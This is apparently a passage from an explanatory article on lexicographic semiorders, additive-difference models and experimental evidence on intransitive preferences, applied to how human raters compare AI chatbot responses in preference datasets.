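The weights help show why this happens. Each extra level of clarity or brevity means accuracy needs a larger weight relative to the rest, so that a response with even the smallest lead in accuracy still wins. When accuracy varies continuously, there is no smallest lead, so no finite weight is large enough.

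You can still score a finite set of responses by ranking them from worst to best and numbering them. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, notes that transitive preferences always have a numerical scale if the options are finite or countable (able to be put in a numbered list). All possible written responses are countable, since you could list them by length and then alphabetically. So some scoring function matches a strict lexicographic rater on every possible text, although a particular neural network may not learn it.

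The remaining difficulties are practical. Ten attributes marked from 0 to 100 have about 10²⁰ combinations, and each needs its own score, which is more scores than a 64-bit number can represent. The score must also jump whenever accuracy changes slightly, whatever happens to the other attributes. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, argue that this discontinuity causes trouble only when options differ by a small margin. Their example is two Samsung phones priced at $479.99 and $599.99. A buyer who picks the cheaper phone because price comes first won't switch if the more expensive one drops slightly in price.

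Mandler describes another solution, which the economist John Chipman proposed in 1960. Chipman replaced the single utility function with an ordered list of utility functions, and the first one that gives two options different values determines the choice. A lexicographic preference over three continuous attributes then needs three scores, one per attribute, whereas a standard reward model produces only one.

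### Ignoring small differences

The strict rule becomes implausible when differences on the first attribute are small. A response with marks of 8.9 for accuracy and 10 for clarity would lose to one with 9.0 and 2. Manzini and Mariotti (2009) make the same point about house buyers in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*. Price may come first, but hardly anyone would give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

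Tversky's remedy was the lexicographic semiorder, which adds a threshold. If the gap on the most important attribute exceeds the threshold, that attribute settles the choice. Otherwise the rater treats the options as tied and moves on to the next attribute. Suppose a rater compares three responses on accuracy first and then clarity, with a threshold of 1 for accuracy. Response A scores (2, 6), B scores (3, 4) and C scores (4, 2).

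| Pair | Gap in accuracy | What settles it | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | clarity, 6 against 4 | A |
| B and C | 1 | clarity, 4 against 2 | B |
| A and C | 2 | accuracy, 2 against 4 | C |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No scores can fit these choices, because they form a cycle. The attribute that settles the choice depends on which two responses the rater is comparing, as in the salient-feature model, a later statistical model of comparisons. Tversky's version had the same numbers, but with job applicants who varied in intelligence and experience.

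Mandler's proof of transitivity relies on the fact that if A ties with B on accuracy and B ties with C, then A ties with C. This is always true of exact ties, but it can fail when a threshold counts small gaps as ties, because two gaps that are each small enough to ignore can add up to one that isn't.

Tversky gives an example of a longer chain. Someone sets out to buy the basic version of a car for $2,089. Power steering would bring the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible, so the buyer adds it. A good radio costs another $47 and power brakes another $64. With every accessory, the car costs $2,593, and the buyer may then prefer the basic version because the extras aren't worth $504.

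### Why a sensible rater might use a threshold

Tversky thought the rule especially appealing when an attribute is hard to judge. An employer who knows that IQ tests are unreliable might ignore a gap of three points or less and pick the more experienced applicant. Accuracy in chatbot responses can be just as hard to measure, since a rater who isn't an expert may easily misjudge it by a point.

Suppose a rater's estimate of each response's accuracy is equally likely to be one point too low, correct or one point too high, and the errors are independent. Two equally accurate responses will then appear to differ two thirds of the time. In those cases, a strict lexicographic rater would choose based on these errors and never consider clarity, which the rater can judge well. If the rater decides on accuracy only when the apparent gap exceeds one point, errors determine the choice in only two of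 nine comparisons, and the rater decides the rest on clarity.

However, the threshold can make the majority preferences form a cycle. With the same errors and the threshold at 1, A beats B two thirds of the time, because B appears more than one point ahead in accuracy only a third of the time. B beats C at the same rate for the same reason. C's true lead over A is two points, and it appears to exceed the threshold two thirds of the time, so C beats A at that rate too. Collecting more judgements would not remove the cycle. Without the threshold, the same errors would produce a consistent order, with C first and A last.

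Tversky doubted that this makes the rule irrational. Judging every attribute precisely takes effort, and a shortcut can approximate a person's considered preferences well unless somebody designs the options to exploit it. But the shortcut does make the outcome depend on the order of comparisons. Because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, whichever response sits out the first round of a knockout wins.

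Asking for a ranking hides circular preferences, because a ranking cannot be circular. Manzini and Mariotti extend the rule to larger sets by eliminating options one attribute at a time. Given A, B and C together, the rater drops A, which is two points less accurate than C, but keeps B, which is only one point less accurate. The rater then chooses B over C for its clarity. If the rater goes on to compare A with C, the ranking is B, C, A. Splitting that ranking into pairs puts B over A, but the same rater would choose A over B if shown only those two.

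### How often cycles would appear

Raters who use thresholds may still produce few cycles. The example produced one because the accuracy scores were just far enough apart and clarity fell as accuracy rose. If the responses were (2, 6), (4, 4) and (6, 2), every gap in accuracy would exceed the threshold, and the choices would match the strict rule. If all three were within a point of each other on accuracy, clarity would decide every choice, again without a cycle.

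Suppose accuracy and clarity are each scored in whole numbers from 0 to 4, with every combination equally likely. With a threshold of 1, a cycle requires three consecutive accuracy scores and clarity scores that strictly fall as accuracy rises. Only 180 of the 15,625 possible triples (about 1.2%) meet both conditions. A positive correlation between the attributes would generally make cycles even rarer. Tversky expected experimenters to miss consistent cycles unless they had a model to guide their choice of options, and he designed the options in his 1969 experiments with the semiorder in mind. A preference dataset with hardly any cycles could therefore come entirely from raters who use thresholds.

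### Weighing differences within each attribute

Tversky also proposed a more general model in which a rater need not ignore any difference. The rater could evaluate each response as a whole and then compare the totals. Or the rater could compare the two responses on accuracy, then on clarity, and so on, and then weigh the advantages and disadvantages. Tversky compares these methods to two kinds of political campaign. In one, each candidate gives a speech covering every issue, and in the other, the candidates take turns on one issue at a time.

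The *additive-difference model* describes the issue-by-issue approach. A rater prefers x to y when

φ₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + φ₂[u₂(x) − u₂(y)] + … > 0.

Here u₁(x) is how good the rater finds x on attribute 1. The function φ₁ converts a gap on that attribute into an advantage. It rises continuously with the gap, and equal leads and deficits have equal and opposite effects, so φ₁(−δ) = −φ₁(δ). If every φ is a straight line, the model reduces to a weighted sum, because a weighted difference between two marks equals the difference between the weighted marks. The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case in which φ for the leading attribute stays at zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

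A rule between those extremes can be compensatory and still produce cycles. Suppose that, for the same three responses, the advantage in accuracy is the square of the gap, so large gaps matter disproportionately, and the advantage in clarity is 0.75 times the gap.

| Pair | Accuracy advantage | Clarity advantage | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 for B | 1.5 for A | A, by 0.5 |
| B and C | 1 for C | 1.5 for B | B, by 0.5 |
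| A and C | 4 for C | 3 for A | C, by 1 |

The choices form the same cycle as before, but this rater takes every difference into account. Raising A's clarity from 6 to 8 would increase its clarity advantage over C to 4.5, and A would win. Under the semiorder, no increase in A's clarity could make it beat C. An experimenter could therefore tell the two raters apart by making A clearer, but not from the cycle alone.

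Tversky proved that the model avoids cycles only in a narrow set of cases. With one attribute, it is always transitive. With two, it is transitive if and only if the two φ functions have the same shape apart from a change of units. For instance, if the rater squared the gaps in both accuracy and clarity, squaring would not change which advantage was larger, so the choices would match those from a weighted sum. With three or more attributes, the model is transitive only if every φ is a straight line.

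With three attributes, a shared shape is no longer enough to prevent cycles. Suppose responses A, B and C score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and every advantage is the square root of the gap. A leads B by one point on accuracy and one on brevity, and trails by two on clarity. A's advantages add up to 2 against 1.41 for B, so A wins. B beats C and C beats A in the same way, because two one-point leads outweigh one two-point lead, although all three responses have the same total score.

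*Tallying*, another rule in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, is the extreme case of this. The rater counts the attributes on which each response is ahead, regardless of by how much. In this example, tallying also produces a cycle, in which each response beats the next by two attributes to one. This is Condorcet's voting paradox again, with one rater's three attributes in place of the earlier three raters.

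There is some reason to expect people to compare this way. Tversky points out that the difference between two accuracy scores is in a single unit, while adding accuracy to clarity requires converting between units. Comparing attribute by attribute also makes it obvious when one option is better on everything, and lets people cancel out differences that look about equal. But Tversky expected people to be more likely to evaluate each option as a whole when the options are displayed one at a time. A rater who finishes one long response before starting the other is arguably seeing them that way.

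### What a cycle can tell you

People took cycles as a sign of non-compensatory choice partly because the semiorder is easy to explain. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) compare a compensatory and a non-compensatory account of the five lotteries in one of Tversky's experiments. From one lottery to the next, the chance of winning rises by 1/24 and the prize falls by 25 cents. As the lotteries get further apart, the strength of preference for the bigger prize changes linearly in the compensatory model, but stays level and then jumps in the non-compensatory threshold model.

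Both models produce cycles if the preference switches from the bigger prize to the better odds at some distance between one step and four, and the cycles are the same. For example, if the switch comes between two and three steps, five of the ten possible triples are circular under either model.

The choice rates do differ. If the log-odds of choosing the bigger prize are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75 for lotteries one, two, three and four steps apart, people would choose it 68%, 56%, 44% and 32% of the time. A threshold model might instead give 62% for the two smaller distances and 38% for the two larger ones. Separating these patterns reliably would take many repeated choices per pair, and preference datasets usually have one.

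So a cycle doesn't prove that a rater refuses to trade attributes off. Nor does the absence of cycles prove that a rater does trade them off, because the strict lexicographic rule never produces cycles and elimination by aspects never produces them in majority choices.

In Tversky's probabilistic version of the additive-difference model, the chance of choosing x is an increasing function of its total advantage. With three or more attributes, either the choice rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity or some of the possible options form a cycle. Elimination by aspects, by contrast, can violate strong stochastic transitivity without producing cycles. If every φ is linear and the increasing function is logistic, the additive-difference model becomes a Bradley-Terry model whose score is additive in attributes.

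The table compares the rules for a single rater with fixed weights, thresholds and φ functions. The last column refers to an exact fit by Bradley-Terry scores.

| Rule | Can majority choices cycle? | Can one score per response give the right order? | Can it give the right choice rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lexicographic | No | Yes, for any finite set | Only in the limit, if the rater never slips |
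| Lexicographic semiorder | Yes | Only where no cycle occurs | Generally not |
| Elimination by aspects | No | Yes, using total weight | Only in special cases, such as when no two responses share an aspect |
| Additive difference | Yes, unless the φ functions meet Tversky's conditions | Only where no cycle occurs | Yes, if every φ is a straight line and the noise is logistic; otherwise generally not |
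| Weighted sum | No | Yes | Yes, if the noise is logistic |

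## What laboratory studies found about intransitive choice

At least seven experiments in the 1950s and early 1960s tested whether people's preferences are transitive, and none found a significant violation. Tversky's 1969 experiments tested whether an experimenter could reliably produce intransitive cycles, and under what conditions, rather than whether preferences are transitive in general. He based the options on the lexicographic semiorder, so that neighbouring options differed little on the leading attribute and the two extremes differed a lot.

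### Five gambles and eight students

Each card showed a gamble's prize as a number and its chance of winning as the black part of a disc. Participants could compare prizes exactly but had to judge probabilities by eye. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better odds when the probabilities were far apart.

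Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates by giving them the four neighbouring pairs and the extreme pair three times each. He kept the eight who mostly took the bigger prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs but mostly took the better odds in the extreme pair. The eight returned once a week for five weeks and chose between the two gambles in each pair a total of 20 times. He mixed in other gambles so that the students wouldn't remember their earlier choices, and the students played some of the gambles they chose for real money.

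The table shows how often one of the eight participants chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column. Gamble E had an 11/24 chance of paying $4.00.

| Gamble | over B | over C | over D | over E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $5.00, chance 7/24 | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| B: $4.75, chance 8/24 | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| C: $4.50, chance 9/24 | | | 80% | 60% |
| D: $4.25, chance 10/24 | | | | 85% |

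One student preferred A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, each at least 75% of the time, but preferred E to A 85% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. His statistical test rejected it at the 0.05 level for five of the six.

In an interview afterwards, one student described choosing the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart, which is almost exactly the semiorder. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

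Tversky tested the students he selected on new choices, so the screening doesn't undermine the finding that six of the eight cycled. But it does mean that six out of eight doesn't show how common cycles are. If none of the ten students he sent away would have cycled, the rate among all 18 would be a third.

The spacing of the gambles mattered too. Tversky gave another 36 students a single session with three sets of gambles and applied the screening criterion to each set. Thirteen students met it with the original gambles, six when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he cut the steps in prize from 25 cents to 10 cents.

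### Choosing college applicants

Tversky's other experiment is closer to judging written responses, because participants couldn't calculate an expected value. Thirty-six undergraduates chose which of two hypothetical applicants to admit to college. Each applicant had percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility, shown as a bar chart. The instructions came close to suggesting the semiorder, because they told participants that ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

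In a preliminary session, participants compared ten applicants in all 45 possible pairs. Applicants with higher ability had lower scores for stability and social facility. Tversky kept the 15 participants who mostly ignored small gaps in ability but mostly chose the applicant with more ability when the gap was large. He then estimated how large the gap had to be to decide each person's choice, and used those thresholds to build new sets of five applicants.

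About two weeks later, the 15 participants judged each new pair three times. They chose the less able applicant in 140 of 180 choices between neighbours, but the more able one in 43 of 45 choices between the two extremes. About 31% of the triples were circular. The weakly transitive choice rates that best fitted the data predicted 20%, and the semiorder predicted 30%.

None of the participants had noticed the cycles in their choices, and a few emphatically denied that there could be any. When shown the record, one said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere," but found the semiorder reasonable after Tversky explained it.

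### One person with several rankings

The main objection to Tversky's conclusion uses Condorcet's voting paradox, with one person's preferences at different times in place of different voters' preferences. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrated it in *Transitivity of Preferences* with a professor who has three places to meet a student and always picks the closer of any two. The professor teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the places' order by distance changes daily. Each day's preferences are transitive, but over many meetings they combine into a cycle in which the professor chooses each place over the next one two thirds of the time.

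A rater could do the same by caring most about accuracy in the morning and brevity by late afternoon. To rule this out, Regenwetter and colleagues use a condition that every mixture of rankings must satisfy, called the *triangle inequality*:

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

Suppose a person ranks X above Y 90% of the time and Y above Z 90% of the time. Each of these fails 10% of the time, so both must hold at least 80% of the time. Whenever both hold, X ranks above Z, so the person must choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would satisfy weak transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. The professor's choices violate weak transitivity but satisfy the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the limit. With up to five options and forced choices, a set of choice rates can come from a mixture of strict rankings if and only if it satisfies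 every triangle inequality.

Elimination by aspects always satisfies the triangle inequality, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, because it is equivalent to drawing a random ranking of the options. Someone who always follows a lexicographic semiorder that produces a cycle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, reaches the largest possible value, 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

The student in the table violates six of the 20 triangle inequalities for five options. For example, A over D (45%) plus D over E (85%) minus A over E (15%) is 115%, above the limit of 100%. But with 20 choices per pair, a rate can easily be ten percentage points off by chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, the p-value for this student was 0.34, which is no evidence against a mixture of rankings. Of the eight students, one clearly failed the test (p = 0.01) and another was borderline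 (p = 0.05).

Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky's test used the wrong statistical distribution. In their reanalysis, only one student's violation of weak transitivity was significant. Ranyard and colleagues, using more accurate methods, put the number at three. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

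They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets: Tversky's gambles adjusted to 2007 prices, cash gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. Only two of the 54 datasets violated the triangle inequalities significantly, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. Both came from the same student.

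This experiment also shows why counting cycles is a poor test for intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues split each student's choices into 20 rounds, with one choice per pair in each round, and counted the circular triples. In some datasets that were consistent with transitive rankings, more than 50 of the 200 triples were circular, about as many as choosing by coin toss would produce. Forced choices contribute to the count, because someone who is indifferent between two options still has to pick one.

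### What the triangle inequality misses

Passing the test doesn't show that a person's preferences are transitive. The threshold rater described earlier, whose estimates of accuracy are off by up to a point, chooses in a cycle where each response beats the next in two thirds of comparisons. These are the same rates as the professor's, so the rater passes, even though the cycle comes from a threshold and not from changing priorities.

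Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, shows that someone whose preferences never change can also fail the test. Suppose a person always prefers X to Y to Z, but picks the wrong option 10% of the time when comparing X with Y or Y with Z, and 30% of the time when comparing X with Z. The choice rates are then 90%, 90% and 70%, which violate the triangle inequality.

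Choice rates don't show which choices occurred together, so Birnbaum prefers the *true-and-error model*. The model assumes that, within a short session, a person has one true preference between two options and mistakenly chooses the other one with probability e. If the person sees the same pair twice, the two answers disagree when exactly one of them is a mistake, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If 32% of people change their answer, e is 0.2.

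The share of people who give the same answer twice then reveals the share p who truly prefer it:

P(X both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

With an error rate e of 0.2, the share p of people who truly prefer X is one half if 34% choose X both times, and zero if only 4% do. The model doesn't assume that anyone's preferences are transitive. For three options, it estimates how many people hold each of the eight possible patterns of preference, including the two that are cycles.

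Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, applied the model to Tversky's gambles. They wrote the chances of winning as numbers and gave each pair twice to 417 students, and to another 327 with prizes a hundred times larger. Most people preferred the gamble with the better odds, even when choosing between neighbouring gambles. For gambles A, C and E, the model estimated that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second truly had circular preferences, in either direction.

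This estimate would miss someone who ignored a one-step difference in probability but not a two-step one, since A, C and E are two steps apart. But there can't have been many such people in the first group, because only 18 of the 417 took the bigger prize in all four neighbouring pairs, and 12 of those ranked all the gambles by prize.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspected that Tversky's discs explained part of the difference. In their next experiment, some participants saw the probabilities only as pie charts, and others saw pie charts with percentages. The estimated share of participants with circular preferences was about 6% with pie charts alone and between 1% and 2% with the percentages added. Birnbaum and Gutierrez attribute the extra cycles to people seeing two similar slices as equal, then weighing probability against prize in the usual way.

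Tversky's screening criterion gives much higher figures than the model. In a follow-up with participants recruited online, about 27% of those who saw only pie charts met the criterion, not far below the 36% in Tversky's second group of students. The model's estimate of the share with circular preferences in the pie-chart group was 5.8%, so most of the people who met the criterion were probably making ordinary mistakes.

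### Looking for semiorders without looking for cycles

*Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* (Birnbaum, 2010) tested three predictions that a semiorder makes besides cycles. The gambles had three attributes: the better prize, the worse prize and the chance of winning the better one.

*Priority dominance* means that once the leading attribute has settled a choice, no change in the others can reverse it. Birnbaum tested this by having participants choose between a 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing, and a 10% chance of $98, otherwise $20. Almost everyone took the second gamble, which guaranteed at least $20. Birnbaum then raised the chance of $100 to 99% and cut the $98 to $22. The gap between the worse prizes was still $20, but now almost everyone took the chance of $100. Someone who decided by the worse prize first would have taken the second gamble both times.

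Other pairs tested the better prize and the probability in the same way, in case people considered one of those first. Of 238 students, 119 gave the same answers to all eight choices when they saw them again. Only 15 of these 119 gave answers that matched any of the 480 semiorders Birnbaum checked, which covered every order of the attributes and every relevant threshold. The answers of 96 matched a model in which people take a weighted average of the prizes, with weights Birnbaum had fixed in advance from earlier research.

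*Attribute integration* means that two changes, each too small to reverse a choice, can reverse it together. A semiorder doesn't allow this in the choices below, which come from an experiment with 242 students.

| Risky gamble | Safe gamble | Chose safe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 11% |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 33% |
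| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 22% |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 79% |

The second row lowers the chance of $100, the third lowers the worse prizes, and the last does both. Under any of the semiorders, a person who chooses the safe gamble in the last row must also choose it in the second or third. The share in the last row should therefore be at most 55% (33% plus 22%), but it was 79%. The same limit applies if people switch semiorders between choices, so changing priorities can't explain the result.

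*Attribute interaction* means that an attribute can affect a choice even when both options have the same amount of it. Birnbaum asked 153 students to choose between a gamble paying $95 or $5 and one paying $55 or $20, with the same chance of the better prize in both. When that chance was 1%, 83% took the safer gamble. When it was 99%, only 17% did. Equal probabilities would not affect the choice in a semiorder or in Tversky's additive-difference model, so the result is evidence against some compensatory rules as well as semiorders.

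As Birnbaum acknowledges, these tests could never have favoured the semiorder over the weighted-average model, because the weighted-average model can also produce the choices that a semiorder allows. The semiorder could at best have fit the choices equally well, and it fit them less well. For gambles with the numbers written out, this is stronger evidence against the semiorder than the scarcity of cycles, because a person can follow a semiorder without ever meeting three options that produce a cycle.

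### Evidence that some cycles are real

Other studies suggest that a minority of people have circular preferences. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, comparing a compensatory additive-difference model with a threshold model that includes the semiorder. A model that produces cycles fit best for two thirds of the participants about whom they could make predictions. The compensatory model did significantly better than the threshold model for about a fifth of all participants, who seem to have weighed every difference and still had circular preferences.

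They also describe a 2014 analysis by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, which found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for three of Tversky's eight students, including the student in the table, whose choices had given a p-value of 0.34. With 20 choices per pair, the conclusion can depend on the method. The p-value shows whether the data could plausibly have come from the mixture of rankings that fits them best, while the 2014 analysis compared how well mixtures and unrestricted choice rates fit the data on average.

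Birnbaum's 2021 experiment collected more data per person. Twenty-two participants saw each pair 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. The gambles came from earlier work by Butler and Pogrebna. In one set, gamble X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5, with each amount equally likely. X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more therefore has circular preferences.

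Seven of the 22 participants showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least some of the time. This is the best evidence in this section that individuals can have such preferences, because Birnbaum estimated each person's error rates separately. But he took the gambles from a design meant to detect the likelier-winner rule. The result doesn't restore support for Tversky's explanation, because that rule is more like tallying than a semiorder.

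Fourteen participants also changed their true preferences during the study, which supports Regenwetter and colleagues' point that one person can hold several rankings. But 21 of the 22 participants tended to give more similar answers in sessions that were closer together. This is a problem for Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test, which assumes that choices are independent.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate preferences from noise. If the noise is lopsided, a person could choose the less preferred option more than half the time, so choice rates alone can mislead. People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Under certain conditions, researchers can therefore use choice rates and response times together to identify which option a person prefers, whatever the shape of the noise.

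The researchers applied this method to two existing sets of choices between lotteries. Among the cycles of options for which they could identify every preference, the preferences were circular in 19% of cycles in one dataset and 14% in the other. These are percentages of cycles, not of people. One of the datasets is also among the four replications that Ranyard and colleagues used, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

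The most common genuine cycles involved a series of small trade-offs. For example, people repeatedly chose a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger prize. This is Tversky's cycle in reverse. It could result from either a semiorder that puts the prize first or a compensatory rule that gives extra weight to large differences in prize.

### Watching what people look at

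Process-tracing studies record which pieces of information people look at, and in what order, which is more direct evidence of how they decide than their choices alone. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist John Payne, participants chose between apartments by uncovering facts such as rent and noise level one at a time. With only two apartments, they tended to look up the same facts about both, as someone weighing everything would. With six or twelve, they often dropped most of the apartments after checking a few facts, much as in elimination by aspects.

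Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson later used a computer that hid each value until the participant moved the mouse over it. In their 1988 experiments with gambles, people under mild time pressure mainly worked faster. Under severe time pressure, they also skipped more information and more often compared the options on one attribute before moving to the next.

A rater with only two chatbot responses to compare is more likely to weigh every attribute, though long responses or a lack of time may lead the rater to skip some. Searching by attribute doesn't prove that a rater is using a non-compensatory rule, because someone following the additive-difference model also searches that way.

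### From gambles to long texts

Tversky chose displays that listed the attributes so that everyone would use the same ones. He worried that one employer might otherwise judge applicants by intelligence and experience while another judged them by competence and sociability. Two raters reading a 300-word response have no such list, so one may treat a missing safety warning as an error and the other as a lack of detail. The percentages from these experiments therefore don't transfer to raters, especially since the researchers chose the gaps between options to produce cycles.

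The pie charts may be a better guide to how raters choose. Cycles were more common when people judged probability by eye, and a rater who judges accuracy without checking the facts makes a similar estimate. Two responses with slightly different numbers of errors may look equally accurate, while a third with many more errors looks clearly worse. That could produce cycles even if the rater is willing to trade accuracy against clarity.

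Birnbaum's finding that small changes add up probably also applies to chatbot responses, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to gambles. An experimenter could test this by comparing the effects of adding a minor error to a response, making it slightly harder to read, and doing both. The interaction between probability and prize is a less reliable guide, because it arises from the fact that a prize matters more when you are likely to win it. Clear writing may similarly count for little when the answer is wrong, but it is hard to guess how politeness and length interact.

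The repeated choices in these studies are the hardest part to copy with AI responses. People can choose between the same two gambles 20 or 60 times without remembering what they chose before, but they would soon recognise a pair of long responses. Researchers could instead show each pair twice to several hundred raters, swapping the positions of the responses, as Birnbaum and Gutierrez did with gambles. Raters might still remember some of their first answers, which would make the estimated error rates too low.

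## Evidence from people who compare AI responses

None of the studies described here fits elimination by aspects or a lexicographic semiorder to people's choices between AI responses. Researchers have studied attribute rules in decisions about who should receive a donor kidney, but those choices were between patients, not texts. The evidence on chatbot responses is indirect, and most of it concerns what raters say about their choices and how often they change them.

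### Why preference datasets rarely contain cycles

A preference cycle needs three responses to the same prompt and a choice within each of the three pairs. The cycle can be attributed to one person only if that person made all three choices. Many datasets don't have three responses to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset with two responses per prompt, which can't contain a cycle whatever rule the raters follow.

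Datasets with more responses per prompt often collect rankings or ratings, which can't contain cycles because both put the responses in order. InstructGPT's labelers ranked their responses, and in the original HelpSteer dataset, one annotator rated each of the four responses to a prompt separately.

Even a complete set of three choices proves little, because people make mistakes. Ideally, the same person would judge the same pairs again, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the most widely used datasets rarely include such repeats.

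Cleaning the data can also hide disagreement between raters who consider the attributes in different orders. Three to five annotators judged most pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and averaged them. Suppose the first response is more accurate and the second is clearer. If three annotators go by accuracy and answer −2, and two go by clarity and answer 2, the cleaning removes the two clarity judgements and the pair looks unanimous. If the annotators split two against two, the three most similar judgements span four points, which is too wide a spread, so Wang and colleagues discard the pair.

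The cleaning also removed pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. The cleaning may well be sensible for training a reward model, since many of the discarded judgements were presumably mistakes. But it makes the data poorly suited to studying differences between raters.

### The reasons raters give

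The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators also explained their choices in writing. Wang and colleagues took one explanation per pair of responses, 6,618 in all, and used a language model to check which attributes the annotator discussed in each one.

| Attribute | Share of explanations that discuss it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness or understanding | 77.5% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
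| Verbosity or succinctness | 23.6% |
| Complexity or simplicity | 8.0% |

The shares add up to about 200%, so the average explanation discusses about two of the five attributes. Only 5.9% of explanations discuss stylistic qualities such as friendliness or politeness.

The table doesn't reliably rank the attributes by importance, because it counts the attributes an explanation discusses, whether or not they decided the choice. An explanation that calls both responses correct still counts towards correctness. One example justification in the guidelines describes both responses as answering the prompt correctly, then gives style, formatting and extra facts as the reasons for preferring one. A lexicographic rater would move on to other attributes after a tie on correctness, but the tie would also make no difference to a rater who adds up all the attributes. Some attributes may come up rarely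 because responses seldom differ on them. Responses in this dataset averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, which leaves little room for a difference.

The order may also come from the guidelines rather than the annotators. The guidelines put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and favored the shorter response if everything else tied. Annotators could call a response "slightly better" only if the two didn't differ in instruction following or correctness. This is close to a lexicographic rule, although the guidelines also mention trade-offs that "should favor higher priority characteristics", which could mean heavier weights. Annotators who followed the guidelines might therefore look non-compensatory even if they would trade attributes off when judging without them.

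The research company Prolific has data on how often attributes conflict. In its HUMAINE project, people talk to two anonymous models about whatever matters to them, compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, and then pick an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, sorts 48,864 decisive votes by how closely these ratings matched the overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly every dimension favoured the winner. In another 41%, some dimensions favoured the winner and the rest were ties. A dimension favoured the loser in only 17%.

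In 83% of votes, the winning response is not behind on any attribute, so compensatory and non-compensatory raters would make the same choice. Many pairs in Şimşek's datasets also involve no conflict between attributes. Prolific calls the other 17% of votes conscious trade-offs, but a rater who puts accuracy first and never trades it away would also pick a response that is more accurate and less friendly. To tell the two kinds of rater apart, you would have to make the losing response increasingly friendly and see whether the choice ever changes.

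The 17% could also be an underestimate, because people who like one model overall tend to rate it higher on everything. Prolific found that a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation in the five ratings.

Some evidence suggests that raters differ in stable ways. Among 9,681 people who made at least two comparisons, individuals repeated the same pattern of wins, ties and losses across the dimensions 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. These people may have fixed priorities, or some could simply call more ties than others. The second explanation fits Prolific's finding that a rater's history helped predict ties but hardly helped predict which response the rater would pick.

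### When principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, looked for priorities in choices that people had already made. They used two public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and a list of 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". GPT-4o judged which response in each pair followed each principle better, or that neither did. At least two principles favoured different responses in 15–20% of pairs.

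Their measure, *principle supremacy*, is the share of conflicts between two principles in which the human label sides with the first:

supremacy of c over d = (conflicts where the label agrees with c) / (all conflicts between c and d).

If "reject cruelty" and "be helpful" favour different responses in 100 pairs, and the human label matches "reject cruelty" in 70 of them, the supremacy of "reject cruelty" over "be helpful" is 0.7. Buyl and colleagues then gave each principle a priority weight, using the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses. In HH-RLHF, no principle won all its conflicts. Rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest weights, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had some of the lowest.

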